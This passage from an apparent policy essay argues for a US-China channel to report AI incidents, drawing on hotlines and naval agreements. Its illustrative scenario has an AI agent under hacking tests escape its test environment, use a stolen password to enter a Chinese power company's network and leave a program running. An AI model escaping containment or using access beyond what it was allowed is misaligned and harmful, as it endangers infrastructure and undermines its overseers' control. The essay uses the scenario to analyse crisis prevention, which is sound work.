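The threshold for reporting is harder to set. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects reporting to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

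Chan's threshold would produce few reports, but it would not cover an agent that has entered a power company's network and not yet damaged anything. A warning is particularly valuable in that case, because the engineers who find the agent may think an enemy is preparing a blackout. Under Triolo's trigger, the two governments would exchange a warning, but might also have to report every agent that used the wrong password on a foreign shopping site.

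A combined rule would avoid both problems. Xiao suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure. They could require a report of any unauthorized access to systems in these categories, and a report about other systems only after serious harm. The list could name sectors such as electricity and hospitals without revealing the addresses of particular computers.

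### Finding out at home

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an agent that an American company has not noticed or has not reported. OpenAI did not come forward until five days after Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into.

Existing laws are too slow for this purpose. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report made within 15 days could come far too late to prevent a retaliatory cyberattack. China requires some victims to report much faster, giving operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents. This helps the Chinese government learn that an intruder is inside a network, but not whose agent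 it is.

A company may also delay because it fears lawsuits or embarrassment. The law could give some protection to companies that report early and punish those that hide an incident. It should also let companies report before they understand the cause. For example, an engineer who can see traffic going to a Chinese power company knows enough to make a first report.

Someone in government has to be able to understand that call. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while the state has the authority to manage a national crisis. She recommends starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

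Armed forces need their own route for reporting incidents because they may not tell a civilian agency about a secret system. Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a dedicated military hotline, which could carry a warning about a drone or a military cyber agent directly between defence staffs. Messages should still be able to pass between the military and civilian routes, because armed forces and companies may discover each other's agents, as when a power company finds one that belongs to a navy.

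### An agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills while American and Chinese ships face each other near Taiwan. Both countries have adopted the reporting rules described above and set up duty desks staffed by technical experts. The times below are illustrative.

1. **09:00.** The agent gets out of its test environment. It uses a stolen password to enter the network of a power company in eastern China, where it installs a small program.
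2. **09:40.** The American company's monitoring software flags the foreign traffic. An engineer stops the agent, but the small program keeps running.
3. **10:00.** The company calls the American duty desk, as the law requires, without waiting to find out how the agent escaped.
4. **10:20.** The desk confirms that the address belongs to a power company. Electricity is on the agreed list, so it makes no difference that the lights are still on.
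5. **10:30.** The desk sends a first message to its Chinese counterpart and a copy over the military hotline. It also alerts the White House.
6. **10:45.** The Chinese desk acknowledges the message and calls the power company, whose engineers disconnect the affected computers and look for the program.
7. **11:15.** The engineers find it where the message said it would be. The Chinese desk informs the country's leaders and sends back two technical questions.

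The first message should be short. It should include the address of the affected network, the time of entry, the agent's assigned task, whether anyone has stopped the agent, and how to remove what it left behind. The Americans should also say what they do not yet know. If they called the incident harmless and engineers then found a second program, China would have reason to distrust the rest of the message.

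The armed forces need the copy because Chinese military specialists might find the program first and think it is preparation for war. Sisson thinks communication about an incident in a nuclear command system or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. But the technical desks should be able to exchange addresses without waiting for the leaders.

Even in this favourable case, the warning arrives 90 minutes after the agent enters the network. That would be early enough to influence a decision that people make over several hours, but far too late for automated defences that escalate within 100 seconds.

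### Whether to believe the message

If the United States told China that an intrusion was not an attack, China would have to consider that this might be a lie. The Straits Times's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a hotline a step in the right direction but found it unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

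Anyone accused of an attack can claim it was an accident, so a denial is weak evidence. But an attacker would rarely report its own program before the victim found it, because the victim would then remove it.

The table puts illustrative numbers on this. It assumes that Chinese officials start out thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely.

| What the United States does | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after an attack | Chance that it was an accident |
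|---|---|---|---|
| Denies any hostile intent once accused | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Reports the program before China finds it | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Reports nothing before China finds it | 60% | 96% | 38% |

An early report raises the estimated probability that the incident was an accident from 50% to 91%. If Chinese officials already believed an attack was nine times as likely as an accident because of the fleets near Taiwan, the same report would raise their estimate only from 10% to 53%. They would probably still put their forces on alert, but they would have a reason to ask questions before retaliating.

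The last row shows a risk in creating the channel. If American companies improved their monitoring enough to report 90% of accidents early, the chance that an unreported intrusion was an accident would fall from 38% to 9%. Concluding that such an intrusion was deliberate would be reasonable on average, but dangerous when a company had failed to detect an intrusion by its own agent. Each government should therefore tell the other which kinds of systems it cannot monitor well.

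The receiver can benefit from the message without believing it. The power company can remove the program either way, and it should keep looking for others because an attacker might reveal one to distract from the rest. Trust matters mainly for deciding whether to retaliate. A sealed activity log could provide more evidence later.

### Hotlines and naval agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it to prevent miscalculations during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. The two countries later created nuclear risk reduction centres, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. So governments can use a hotline to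 make accusations as well as explain accidents.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent problem. American and Soviet warships had been following and harassing each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies also exchanged information through their attachés and met every year to review incidents.

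Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards but did not stop. Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain part of the decline. The navies continued the reviews through the tense 1980s. Officers on both sides had a personal interest in the result because their own ships might collide.

The agreement relied on captains to recognise signals and use their judgement. CNAS points out that a person can understand an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. An equivalent agreement for drone boats would have to specify which signals their software must recognise. The two navies could test that recognition together, using unarmed boats.

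China and the United States signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It created regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but, unlike the 1972 agreement, did not set detailed rules for encounters. The two militaries agreed on non-binding rules in 2014.

The 1998 agreement was of little help in the first hours after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer.

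The problem has since recurred. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement, and they did not resume until April 2024. China also suspended the military hotline, and the two countries have rarely used it since they agreed to restore it in November 2023, according to UA.News. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

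Chinese officials may avoid a call because they cannot speak before the leadership has settled its position. Suspending talks is also a way to protest. Some Chinese officers also think crisis channels make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, and so encourage the United States to continue.

An AI channel could reduce the first of these problems by using written messages, because a duty officer could confirm receipt and forward an address to a power company without stating China's political position. The two governments could also agree to keep this technical service running when they suspend other talks. Nothing would force them to keep the agreement, but either country would risk a blackout of its own by breaking it.

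### Secrets and delay

Reporting an incident can expose weaknesses. If the agent entered through a software flaw that nobody else knew about, China would need to know about the flaw to fix it, but American spies might be using the same flaw elsewhere. A report can also reveal how good the agent is at hacking, and China's reply may show how long it took to find the agent.

Triolo told VOA that a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A first message could leave out the model's name and most technical details. With an unknown flaw, a government would still have to decide whether keeping a spying tool is worth the risk that its rival will mistake an accident for an attack. For an agent in a power grid, giving up the tool seems better.

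Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the United States and China to agree on these matters before a crisis. They propose a standing dialogue, modelled partly on the 1998 maritime agreement, to develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and military cyber specialists. Existing defence channels, such as the Defense Telephone Link, would handle military AI in the physical world.

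They argue that the United States and China can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The record of the maritime consultations only partly supports this. The consultations resumed after each breakdown, but they were unavailable from 2022 to 2024, when tensions over Taiwan made them particularly valuable. Regular meetings can establish what a message should contain, but they do not guarantee a reply.

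A government might also use talks to stall, discussing definitions to appear responsible while it develops more dangerous systems. War on the Rocks concedes that negotiating can become an end in itself and that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

But the planned channel requires neither country to stop developing AI while they talk, so a rival gains little by dragging out the talks. Delay would be more dangerous if the United States postponed its own safety rules until China agreed to similar ones. War on the Rocks also argues that well-defined efforts to communicate are often better than none, and that a departure from expected behaviour can be an early warning. If China reported small incidents for two years and then suddenly stopped, American officials would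 at least know that something had changed.

The dispute over technology has not stopped the talks so far. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Trump and Xi still met three days later. Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Chan has suggested that Trump is willing to discuss AI with China partly because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, American interest in the talks could weaken as China catches up.
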